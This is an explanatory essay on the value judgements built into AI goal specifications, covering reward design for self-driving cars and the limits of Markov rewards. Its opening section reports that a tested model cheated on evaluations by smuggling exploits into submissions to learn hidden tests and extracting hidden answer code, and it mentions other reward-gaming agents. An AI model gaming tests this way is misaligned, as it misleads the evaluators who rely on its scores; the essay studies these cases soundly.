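# Value judgements in specifying acceptable outcomes for one agent or several

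## What a goal specification is and where value judgements enter it

A goal specification determines what an artificial agent aims for or avoids. An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The specification can be a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour), a constraint, a set of examples or a written rule. Whatever its form, someone has to decide which outcomes count, how much of one to give up for another, and where "good enough" or "too harmful" begins. These decisions are value judgements, meaning claims about what is good, permissible or important that facts alone do not settle. They are part of what researchers call the value alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act in line with human values.

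Value judgements are easy to overlook in a goal specification because they often appear only as a number or a scoring rule, as in tests of AI models.

### One set of runs, three results

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published in June a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It tried to place the model on its usual scale, the 50% time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced this measure: the time that humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The calculation, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, has the testers run a model about eight times on each task, time humans on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

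p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. A two-hour horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks by how long they take a human expert, and the model itself may have finished in minutes.

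The curve starts from a list of runs, each marked as a success or a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol the marking became the whole difficulty, because the testers caught it cheating more often than any other public model they had run on the same software. METR counts as cheating any behaviour that raises the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In some runs the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon then depended on what the testers did with such runs:

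| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (the standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (testers discard them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It instead based its view that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. The gap is large enough to change how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks.

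More testing could not have settled which figure to report, because the figures estimate different quantities. More runs would narrow the intervals, and they are badly needed for the 71-hour estimate, since discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. But counting cheats as failures would still measure what the model achieves within the rules, and counting them as successes would still measure what it can get past the scorer by any means. The choice between them depends on what the number is for. Someone who wants to give the model a week of programming has good reason to prefer the first quantity, while someone who worries about what it could do to a badly secured computer system has some reason to look at the second, because finding an exploit is also a skill.

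Facts bear on the choice but don't settle it. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might well leave fewer disputed runs, but the remaining ones would still need a ruling. Better statistics can improve the measurement of time horizons, but they can't determine whether a run that read the hidden answer should count as a success. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

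The testers needed a value judgement even though their tasks leave little room for one. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the measure, quotes the researchers' own list of differences between their tasks and real work. A program can score every task automatically, which tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments", and no task involves another autonomous agent.

More open-ended tasks need more value judgements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published newer results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a description of some of the tasks. In one task, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and staff scored the designs and found none useful. No program could have checked whether the designs were useful,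 and the staff judged them by their own idea of usefulness.

A scoring rule for a test and a reward function for training both turn behaviour into numbers. Mistakes matter more in training, because a developer who rewards cheating teaches the agent to cheat, whereas a tester who counts cheating as success publishes a misleading figure.

### The decision model

Most technical work on goal specifications describes the agent's situation with a model called the Markov decision process. For a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building, a *state* describes how things are at one moment, such as where the robot is, which parcels it holds, and which doors are open. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as moving forward or waiting. *Transitions* are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. For example, moving forward on a wet floor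 might carry a 98% chance of arriving and a 2% chance of a fall. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what the agent does in each situation.

The *reward* is the number that the agent receives at each step, say +10 for a delivered parcel and −1 for every minute that passes. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Adding them up gives the *total return*:

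G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Because of chance, the same policy can lead to different totals. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G weighted by the probability of each course of events.

Transitions are matters of fact, so an engineer who is wrong about how slippery the floor is can find out by testing it. Whether a parcel is worth ten minutes is a value judgement that no experiment on the floor can settle. The discount factor γ also affects which plan the agent chooses, even if designers choose it to keep an endless sum finite. Suppose one plan yields a reward of 1 now and another yields 2 after ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 0.70 and the agent takes the quick plan; with γ = 0.99, it is worth about 1.81 and the agent waits. Describing the state also involves a choice about what matters. If the description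 leaves out scratches on the walls, no reward that depends on the state can take account of them.

An agent can score very well and still fail to do what its designers wanted. In the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles indefinitely, scoring highly but never finishing the race. This was a failure only because the designers wanted the agent to finish the race, which the score did not take into account.

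### The desirable and the acceptable, the outcome and the route

A reward function ranks policies by their total return, and that ranking is a judgement about what is desirable. Deciding what is acceptable is a separate judgement, which requires a threshold between permitted outcomes and the rest. Doubling every reward in the parcel example would double every total without changing the ranking of policies, so no particular total means "enough" until someone sets the threshold there. An agent that simply maximises return ignores the threshold. It chooses the top-ranked policy even when every available policy is dreadful, and it rejects a perfectly good policy for one that scores a hundredth of a point higher.

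People can agree on how to rank outcomes and still disagree about which ones are acceptable. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) discusses content moderation on social media, where cultures and groups differ over what is acceptable or harmful, and one person may find a sarcastic meme funny while another finds it offensive. Two moderators might put the same hundred posts in the same order, from mild to vicious, and still disagree about where removal should start, which refining the order would not resolve.

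The outcome is also distinct from the way the agent reached it. A model can pass every test by writing a working program or by extracting the answer, and a reward that depends only on the final state will be the same in both cases. A designer who cares about the difference can reward steps along the way, forbid certain actions, or widen "outcome" to mean the whole course of events. Each of these requires someone to decide which routes are illegitimate. METR, for example, defines cheating partly in terms of "expected" constraints, which include what the testers had in mind as well as what they had written down. Moral theories also disagree about whether only results matter. Classical utilitarianism judges an act by the happiness it produces, while theories of rights rule out some acts however good the result.

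### Where the judgements enter

With the model in hand, it is possible to say where value judgements get into a specification. There are at least six places.

- Someone chooses which outcomes to measure, and the choice can swamp everything else: METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.
- Someone chooses whose outcomes count, so that the parcel robot's reward may include the recipient's wait and leave out the cleaner who has to keep stepping aside.
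- The period matters, through the discount factor and through the moment at which the designer stops counting.
- Different goods need an exchange rate, such as how many minutes of delay equal one broken parcel or, in a reward function for driving, how much faster travel makes up for a crash.
- Maximising an expected total builds in an attitude to risk, since it treats a certain 10 and a coin toss between 0 and 20 as equally good, and plenty of people would not.
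- Harm is a change for the worse compared with some baseline, and "how things were before the agent acted" can give a different answer from "how things would have gone had it done nothing".

A designer who never thinks about these questions still answers them, because leaving an outcome out of the reward function gives it a weight of zero relative to the others.

A goal written in ordinary language still requires value judgements, though they may be harder to see. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory as good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to the same value. An agent instructed to "do what is good for the community" would still need to know how much pollution to accept in return for jobs, which the instruction does not specify.

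### Technical and normative parts, and the hope of staying neutral

Work in the philosophy of AI divides alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, to encode. For example, detecting that GPT-5.6 Sol read a hidden answer is technical work, but deciding how such a run should count is normative.

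The choice of method may narrow the range of values that a system can be given later, so engineers may not be able to build a system that accepts any set of values and postpone choosing between them. An agent that maximises a total over time resembles a utilitarian, who also seeks the largest total. A right that no amount of benefit to others can outweigh is much harder to express as part of such a total.

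Designers can reply that they need not judge what is good, because they can build the agent to follow instructions, or to learn what people prefer and act on that. The value judgements would then belong to the people the agent serves. This is a serious reply, because a company that hard-codes its own view of a good life into a product for millions of people imposes more on them than one that builds an agent to take direction.

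But somebody still has to choose whose instructions the agent follows. Tzeng and Dignum describe a manager who tells an employee to withhold information from a client during a negotiation, although the employee values honesty. An assistant that obeyed the manager would be taking a side against the client. Learning from preferences also requires choosing whose behaviour to learn from, and whether to include people who are cruel or badly informed. Even a complete record of what people do does not establish what an agent ought to do. Tzeng and Dignum therefore treat combining or reconciling different people's values as a normative problem and "not merely an optimization problem".

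An agent will also face situations that its instructions don't cover. No task description lists every exploit that a tester would object to, and an agent fast enough to be useful will often act before it can ask anyone. Its designers are responsible for what it does by default in these situations, whether they chose that behaviour or let training produce it. They can make fewer such choices, make them openly and leave them easy to change, but they cannot avoid them entirely. This is why some philosophers have turned from looking for the correct values to looking for fair ways to choose values among people who disagree.

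## How a reward function sets acceptable risks without stating them

A reward function for a self-driving car usually penalises crashing and rewards progress towards the destination. It rarely specifies how many crashes are acceptable, but the sizes of the penalty and reward imply an answer, because an agent that maximises expected return will accept some risk of the penalty for some chance of the reward. The amount of risk it will accept can be calculated with simple arithmetic. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed a method for doing this and applied it to published research.

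### The indifference test

The test compares three courses of events: the car crashes halfway to its destination, it stays parked, or it completes the trip. Almost anyone would rank these from worst to best in that order. Now suppose that setting out is a gamble, with probability p of completing the trip and 1 − p of crashing. If p is close to 1 the gamble beats staying parked, and if p is close to 0 it doesn't. Somewhere in between lies the indifference point, where the two are equally good:

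G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total return, here without discounting, since Knox and colleagues treat the discount factor as an aid to learning and not as part of the driving task. A probability per trip is hard to judge, so they convert it into kilometres per collision:

km per collision = ([p/(1 − p)] + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of completed trips for every crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip that ends in the crash.

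Suppose a reward function gives 0 for staying parked, +10 for a completed trip and −90 for a crash. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of completing a trip is p = 0.9, or nine completed trips per crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway through on average, that is one crash every 95 km. A car that crashes even slightly less often gets a higher expected return by driving. To lower the threshold to one crash per 100,000 km, the designer would need to set the reward for a crash to about −99,995.

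A penalty of −90 may look severe, but it has no meaning apart from the other numbers in the reward function. If a completed trip earned +1 instead of +10, the same −90 would imply one crash per 905 km. If the designer instead kept the +10 and added a charge for wasting time, so that a parked car ended up with −5, the implied distance per crash would fall from 95 km to about 62 km, loosening the safety standard by about a third. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) likewise finds hand-set crash penalties hard to interpret, because their effect depends so heavily on the size of the other terms.

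### Nine reward functions for driving

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on training driving agents by reinforcement learning, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined 10 closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They could apply the test to 9 of these, but not to the tenth, where collisions appeared to be impossible.

Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. For these there is no indifference point to calculate, since even a car that crashed on every trip would score better by setting out. Four of the nine show how this happens, or how a designer can avoid it:

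| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| General driving in the CARLA simulator, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner, 1 km | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the CARLA example, the car earns one point per metre and loses 0.00002 points if it is wrecked in a crash, which is equivalent to losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It loses 2 points for straying fully into the other lane. The roundabout agent loses 10 points for a collision, which it earns back in about two tenths of a second at its best speed. In the third case, the final penalty is 50 points for either a collision or running out of time. Only the intersection task has the right order, and its indifference point is 0.11 km per collision.

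An agent trained on the CARLA reward still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the remaining points. But in a severe storm, when a person may decide not to go out, an agent that can't drive safely enough gets more reward for going out and crashing than for staying put.

The strictest of the nine belonged to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds on a 40-metre course. It deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second, and 0.1 points for every tenth of a second. Knox and colleagues calculate p = 0.9617, or 1.02 km per collision. Arriving earns no reward, so driving is worthwhile only because waiting also loses points. A car that waits until the simulation cuts off after two minutes loses 120 points, against about 31 for a completed trip. A one-minute cutoff would raise the standard to about 3.2 km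 per collision, so a setting that the original researchers used to stop overlong simulations can change the implied safety standard by a factor of three. With no cutoff, waiting roughly 39 minutes would lose as many points as a crash at the car's average speed, so a car stuck behind an obstacle would eventually score better by driving into it.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group that crashes most, drive per police-reported collision. They then multiplied the crash risk by 37 to account for drunkenness. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favour driving with 2,000 times as many crashes as this hypothetical drunk teenager would have.

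That comparison is rough, and in places unfair. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where road safety is the wrong standard. LeTS-Drive's average speed was about walking pace, and police reports would include few collisions at that speed. But its penalty rises with speed, and a collision at 36 km/h, with everything else unchanged, would raise the figure only to about 45 km, compared with around 2,000 km for the drunk teenager. Some trip lengths are also guesses, although no plausible correction would close a gap of this size.

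The tolerance for crashes in these figures was a by-product of whatever weights made learning work, and probably nobody had calculated it. The researchers were training simulated cars and generally judged the results by measures other than the return, so the figures shouldn't be read as their opinions about road deaths. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove to their satisfaction.

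### Outcomes left out, and outcomes lumped together

The test only works if the reward function has a term for crashes. Many outcomes have no term, and the agent will sacrifice them without limit for the smallest gain in anything the reward function includes. Knox and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues for the point that an omission "implicitly expresses indifference". A reward for progress that ignores the passengers' experience favours violent braking and acceleration whenever they save a tenth of a second. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine publications that left out comfort, and they report that the reward functions they reviewed consistently overlooked economic costs such as fuel.

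Leaving an outcome out of a reward function can be harmless. The tenth reward function in the closer review had no crash penalty and needed none, because crashes didn't occur in its simulation. It would become dangerous if someone reused it where cars can collide. Adding a term for every conceivable outcome can count the same harm twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills both count the damage to the car, so together they may give it more weight than anyone intended.

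Terms can also leave out distinctions. The simplest crash penalty is one fixed number, which, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, treats a slow bump the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One of the rewards in the 2021 study took off 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree. Its designers had decided that people matter more than trees, but the penalty was the same for denting a car door as for killing a pedestrian. The reward function for Sony's racing agent GT Sophy goes further into moral judgement by estimating who was at fault in a collision and adding a larger penalty if the agent's own car was to blame.

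Even a reward for progress contains a value judgement. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. One taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average half a route, so they score the same, but Knox and colleagues would much rather have the second, as would most commuters. The linear formula treats half a journey as worth half as much as a whole one, which is false for most journeys.

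### Rewarding the means

Designers often add reward for behaviour that they think will help, such as staying near the centre of the lane, which is called reward shaping. It gives a learner some guidance before it has ever reached the destination. This makes it tempting for a long drive, where most of what matters comes at the end.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, and thought 2 more arguably did. Some rewarded overtaking or keeping a distance from other vehicles. Others penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on. Each reward or penalty reflects a belief about how to drive well, but once it has a weight in the total reward, the agent optimises for it as an end in itself. A penalty for changing lanes still applies when changing lanes would take the car further from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.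 The researchers who used the racing game noted that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Trading one real goal against another can be reasonable. A car that accepts slightly higher fuel costs to avoid a collision has done well if the reward function gives fuel use and collisions the right weights. But a car that accepts a higher risk of collision to stay centred in its lane has given up some safety, which people want, for lane-centring, which was only supposed to help the car drive safely.

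A designer can add rewards that guide a learner, which is called shaping, without changing which policies are best. The usual starting point is a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer gives each state a potential, for example one that rises nearer the destination, and rewards only changes in potential. Without discounting, these rewards add up over a whole trip to the final potential minus the first. If every way of ending the trip has the same final potential, shaping adds the same total whatever the car does. A car that crashed halfway would then lose the points it had collected for half the distance. In the CARLA reward it keeps them, which accounts for nearly all of the 501 points. Eight of the closely examined publications used shaping, but none explicitly separated the extra rewards from the real goal or discussed guarantees that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

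Whether a reward term counts as shaping can depend on what people value. One of the two doubtful cases rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. Some American states require this by law, so there the term measures compliance, which many people would count among the goals of driving. In a state without such a law, the term is only a hint about technique. The standard advice to reward outcomes and leave the method to the agent is sound for turn signals, but designers can't use it to work out which methods people care about for their own sake.

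### Can a learner cope with the real penalty?

Researchers have a practical reason to use mild crash penalties. Early in training, an agent crashes constantly, and if it loses 99,995 points each time, it will soon learn that the best policy is not to move. In the earlier example, an agent that completes nine trips out of ten would average about −9,990 points per trip with that penalty, against 0 for staying parked. *LA-RL* (2025), which proposes a method for motorway driving, similarly criticises common combinations of speed and collision rewards because they can produce overly conservative behaviour.

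A large crash penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly not to drive at all, but Knox and colleagues argue that this problem comes from the learner rather than the task. With +10 for success, an agent that completes half its trips breaks even at a crash penalty of 10, one that completes 99% breaks even at 990, and one that completes 99.99% breaks even at 99,990. The penalty that just keeps an agent driving therefore depends on how good it already is, although the harm done by a crash does not. They recommend setting the true penalty according to real-world risk tolerance and using temporary reward shaping, in which training starts with a small crash penalty that rises to the true value as the agent improves. Starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well would also help.

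This seems right in principle, because it keeps a teaching aid from accidentally becoming a safety standard. Whether it works in practice was still an open question in 2021, when Knox and colleagues listed an empirical demonstration as future work. More detailed rewards do seem to help. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), adding risk terms to a basic driving reward cut the collision rate from 42.5% to 35.5% in one traffic setting. But that rate is still far too high for driving to score better than staying parked if the collision penalty is set to accept one crash per 100,000 km.

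### Rewards written by language models

The 2021 figures describe the field as it was then. The review by Abouelazm and colleagues comes closest to a later audit. The only method they found for validating a reward function was the set of manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed, and they did not recalculate kilometres per collision. Meanwhile, researchers have begun to let language models write the reward code, train an agent on it and revise the code based on the results.

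In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a model to write reward functions for an agent meant to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. All 200 of the functions they analysed penalised collisions and leaving the track. 55% also rewarded staying near the centreline, the same kind of shaping that had held back the earlier racing agent. The researchers took no special care over the weights. The model set them as it wrote the code, and in effect the weights determined how many collisions a better finishing position could offset.

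Ma and colleagues set limits on collision time and time off the course at the worst results among five trained copies of GT Sophy. All 10 final agents stayed within these limits when a person commented on the best agent after each round, but only 3 did when a language model supplied the comments. In a further experiment, they adjusted the weights of one poor reward function until it correlated almost perfectly with a good one. The retrained agent finished in better positions but collided more. Two reward functions can evidently be this closely correlated and still set different levels of acceptable contact.

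Results for ordinary driving look worse, though they come from a competitor. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that two methods with model-written rewards had collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930 throughout training. The collisions were mild, at about half a kilometre per hour, but an agent that collides with something on most trips has not learned to drive acceptably.

Having a good score to aim for doesn't prevent unacceptable behaviour either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that automate reward writing, partly by using the reward that came with each simulated environment. One agent scored well by that measure at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. On humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies exceeded 75% of the reference reward,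 and the raters found all 9 unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but the force on the patient's arm is clearly unacceptable whatever the raters thought. The task description specified the goal but left out much of how to achieve it, and the score did not make up for the omission.

A developer could catch some of these errors by running an indifference test on a model-written driving reward before training. The test requires only the reward code, a trip length and a few assumptions about speed. The developer would still need a figure to compare the result with to decide whether it was acceptable.

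### Who could supply the true tolerance?

Knox and colleagues say that the risk tolerance should come from the people with a stake in the driving, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents. The weight each group deserves may differ between regions and vehicles, and Knox and colleagues offer no procedure for deciding it.

Existing law gives a rough idea of how much crash risk people accept. American society allows 16-year-olds to drive and forbids drunk driving, so the crash rate it tolerates might lie somewhere between the rates for those two groups. But people accept the risk from teenagers partly because drivers need practice to become experienced, and a company selling thousands of identical cars can't easily use the same justification. Laws are also evidence of what people put up with, which is weaker than evidence of what they would agree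 to.

For a more exact answer, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in a currency, based on what people would pay for it. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, known as the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $10 more than staying at home, and consider only fatal crashes with one victim. Driving and staying at home then come out equal at one death per 1.16 million completed trips, or about 11.6 million km. An advantage of this method is that anyone can see the assumption and argue with it. But the passenger gets the $10, while a pedestrian may bear the risk. Adding up gains and losses across everyone treats that exchange as fair, even though the pedestrian might disagree.

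A single figure for acceptable risk may also not suit every trip the same person makes. Knox and colleagues give the example of someone going to a drug store, who might need urgent medication or might want a snack. Staying parked could be a disaster if they need medication but is a minor nuisance if they want a snack, so the acceptable risk of setting out differs. The car will seldom have this information, though a passenger could choose to provide it.

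Even if a regulator set a limit of one crash per 100,000 km, the designer would have to convert it into a crash penalty, and recalculate that penalty whenever the trip length, the time penalty or the reward for arrival changed. Stating the limit in the specification as an explicit constraint would avoid this, and would let people who have never seen the reward code object to it.

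## Specifying acceptable sets and thresholds instead of a score to maximise

Instead of scoring everything an agent might do, a designer can specify which behaviour is acceptable and rule out the rest, as with an explicit limit on crashes. This requires less than a full ranking, but for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward function of the usual kind gives every policy in the set a higher total return than every policy outside it.

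### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants from a learning agent, Bob, but can tell him only through rewards. Alice might start with a *set of acceptable policies*, all the policies she would be content with. Her rewards have to be *Markov*, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. This is the standard assumption in reinforcement learning.

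A reward function can match Alice's set of acceptable policies in two ways. In the *equal* version, all the acceptable policies share the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one. In the *range* version, the acceptable policies can have different expected returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

Some sets have no matching reward in either version. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and an office, and on each visit leaves that room's door open or shut. The building manager wants exactly one of the doors open, because the floor gets stuffy with both shut and smoke could spread with both open. She doesn't mind which one it is. If the state records only which room the robot is in, the total return is the sum of a kitchen part, which depends on how the robot leaves the kitchen door, and an office part, which depends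 on the office door. Writing G(kitchen, office) for the total,

G(open, shut) + G(shut, open) = G(open, open) + G(shut, shut)

because both sides add up the same four parts. If the two acceptable policies both have the highest possible return, M, the left side is 2M. Neither policy on the right can exceed M, so both must equal M as well. Any reward that makes "a different action in each room" optimal therefore makes "the same action in both rooms" optimal too. The range version fails for the same reason, since the acceptable pair can't both beat the unacceptable pair and still have the same sum.

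Except for the doors, this two-state example comes from Abel and colleagues, who find that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor lets a reward function express the acceptable set.

The equal and range versions give different results if the manager relaxes her rule and forbids only having both doors open. No reward works in the equal version, because if the three acceptable policies tied, the forbidden one would, by the same equation, tie with them. A reward of 1 for every door left shut now works in the range version: two shut doors score highest, one shut door scores less, and two open doors score nothing. But an agent that maximises this reward will shut both doors every time, even though the manager called all three policies acceptable and never expressed a preference among them.

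Another example is "always move in the same direction". On a grid where the state is the robot's position, Alice accepts only a robot that always goes north, always south, always east or always west. The reward for going north from a given square is the same whether the robot kept its direction, having arrived from the south, or changed it, having arrived from the west. Many human conventions have this structure. People in a country can reasonably all drive on the left or all drive on the right, but not on the left in one street and on the right in the next.

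A Markov reward could express both rules if the state also recorded the position of the other door, or the robot's last move. Abel and colleagues say that rewards based on history deserve study, but they point out that the number of possible histories grows very fast. Thirty choices between two actions produce more than a billion. Adding to the state works for the doors, where one extra fact is enough. In general, though, the designer must foresee which parts of the past people will care about and build them into the state before writing any reward.

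Inexpressible sets also seem to be fairly common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies for each setting, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward, and the equal version failed more often than the range version. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. If this one holds more widely, a single reward is less likely to accommodate ideas of acceptable behaviour that differ greatly.

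### Finding a reward, or finding that none exists

Alice doesn't have to guess whether her set has a matching reward. Abel and colleagues give a method based on linear programming, a standard technique for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. For the equal version it works like this:

1. For each acceptable policy π, compute ρ(s, a), the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is then V(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) × R(s, a), where R(s, a) is the reward that Alice has to find.
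2. List the *fringe*, which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state, and compute the same visit counts for it.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal returns, and to beat every fringe policy by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, these rewards match the set. If it isn't, no Markov reward does.

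With the two doors, the fringe consists of "both open" and "both shut", and the equation above rules out a positive margin, so the method reports that there is no solution.

Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work. With ten states and four actions there are more than a million policies, but each has only 30 neighbours that differ from it in one state. The shortcut is valid because any policy that isn't optimal can reach an optimal one through a chain of improvements, each changing the action in one state. The optimal policy must be acceptable, because a chain of improvements leading out of the acceptable set would have to pass through the fringe, where returns are lower. A chain that starts at an unacceptable policy must therefore enter the acceptable set, and the last policy before it enters is in the fringe. The starting policy can't be better than that fringe policy, which is worse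 than every acceptable one.

The method needs rewards that can take any value. If Alice restricts them to simple values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, and no known method stays fast on large cases. She also has to know the environment exactly and be able to list the acceptable policies, which is realistic in a grid world but rarely in a setting as complex as a city.

Abel and colleagues tried the method on a textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. Their acceptable set contained two extremely cautious policies. Next to the fire, the robot chooses a safe direction and relies on slipping to make progress. A learner given the computed reward quickly found one of these policies. A learner given the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, settled on policies that on average differed slightly from both. This shows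 that the usual reward favours a different degree of caution from that of the listed policies. It doesn't show that the computed reward is better for learning in general, because its designers already knew which policies they wanted.

A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose a robot starts in room A or room B with equal chance, and behaves acceptably only if it presses a green button in A and a red one in B. In one building, green keeps the robot where it is and red moves it to the other room, so acceptable behaviour means staying in A and leaving B, and a reward of 1 for being in A and −1 for being in B works. In another building the buttons do the opposite and only the opposite reward works, so no reward that depends on the room alone fits both buildings. A reward that also depended on the action could solve this case by rewarding the right button in each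 room, and Abel and colleagues only suspect that similar failures exist for such rewards. They also show that their method extends to any finite list of environments and finds a common reward if there is one, though Alice still has to know which environments are on the list.

### Several objectives and attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, set a stricter test by asking whether a reward can rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They do this because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also needs to be right about the mediocre policies that training might produce.

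They start with agents that have several rewards to balance, such as speed and safety. Their main theorem is that a single Markov reward can reproduce the right order only if the balance is a fixed weighted sum, so many points of safety for one point of speed. That excludes several rules that people often want:

- put safety strictly first, and use speed only to break ties;
- judge a policy by whichever of its totals is lowest;
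- count how many thresholds a policy meets;
- maximise speed among the policies that reach a given level of safety.

The exceptions are cases where the rule has nothing to do, for example because every policy already meets the safety threshold.

Risk aversion poses a similar problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such a person with a curved utility function, in which each extra point adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a designer can't rewrite the rewards so that the agent's total follows this curve. If two reward functions rank every possible course of events in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one total is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so the attitude to risk stays the same.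 A designer can do it in environments where every state has only one possible past, but this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting rewards would not work elsewhere.

Their third group of tasks concerns what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the starting point". In any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the right order, because the designer can list the states from which the agent can return. But no single reward is right in every environment unless the instruction is trivial.

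Designers can still build agents for these tasks, and Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for many of them. These algorithms need more information than a single reward to sum.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses several reward totals and sets a minimum for each. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum, and the agent doesn't have to maximise any of the totals. This makes it easy to express the exactly-one-door rule, which no single reward can express. Each time the robot leaves a door open, the first total gains 1 point and the second loses 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the second total is always the negative of the first. The first total is 10 if the robot leaves both doors open and 0 if it leaves both shut. If the robot starts in the kitchen, the first total is about 5.3 when it opens only the kitchen door and about 4.7 when it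 opens only the office door. Minimums of 2 for the first total and −8 for the second therefore accept only the two policies that open exactly one door. Together, these minimums require the first total to be between 2 and 8, a range the agent can't aim for by simply maximising or minimising that total.

Miura proves that this works for any set of deterministic policies, as long as no unacceptable policy behaves identically to an acceptable one. It never requires more totals than there are unacceptable policies, though that could be far too many for anyone to read.

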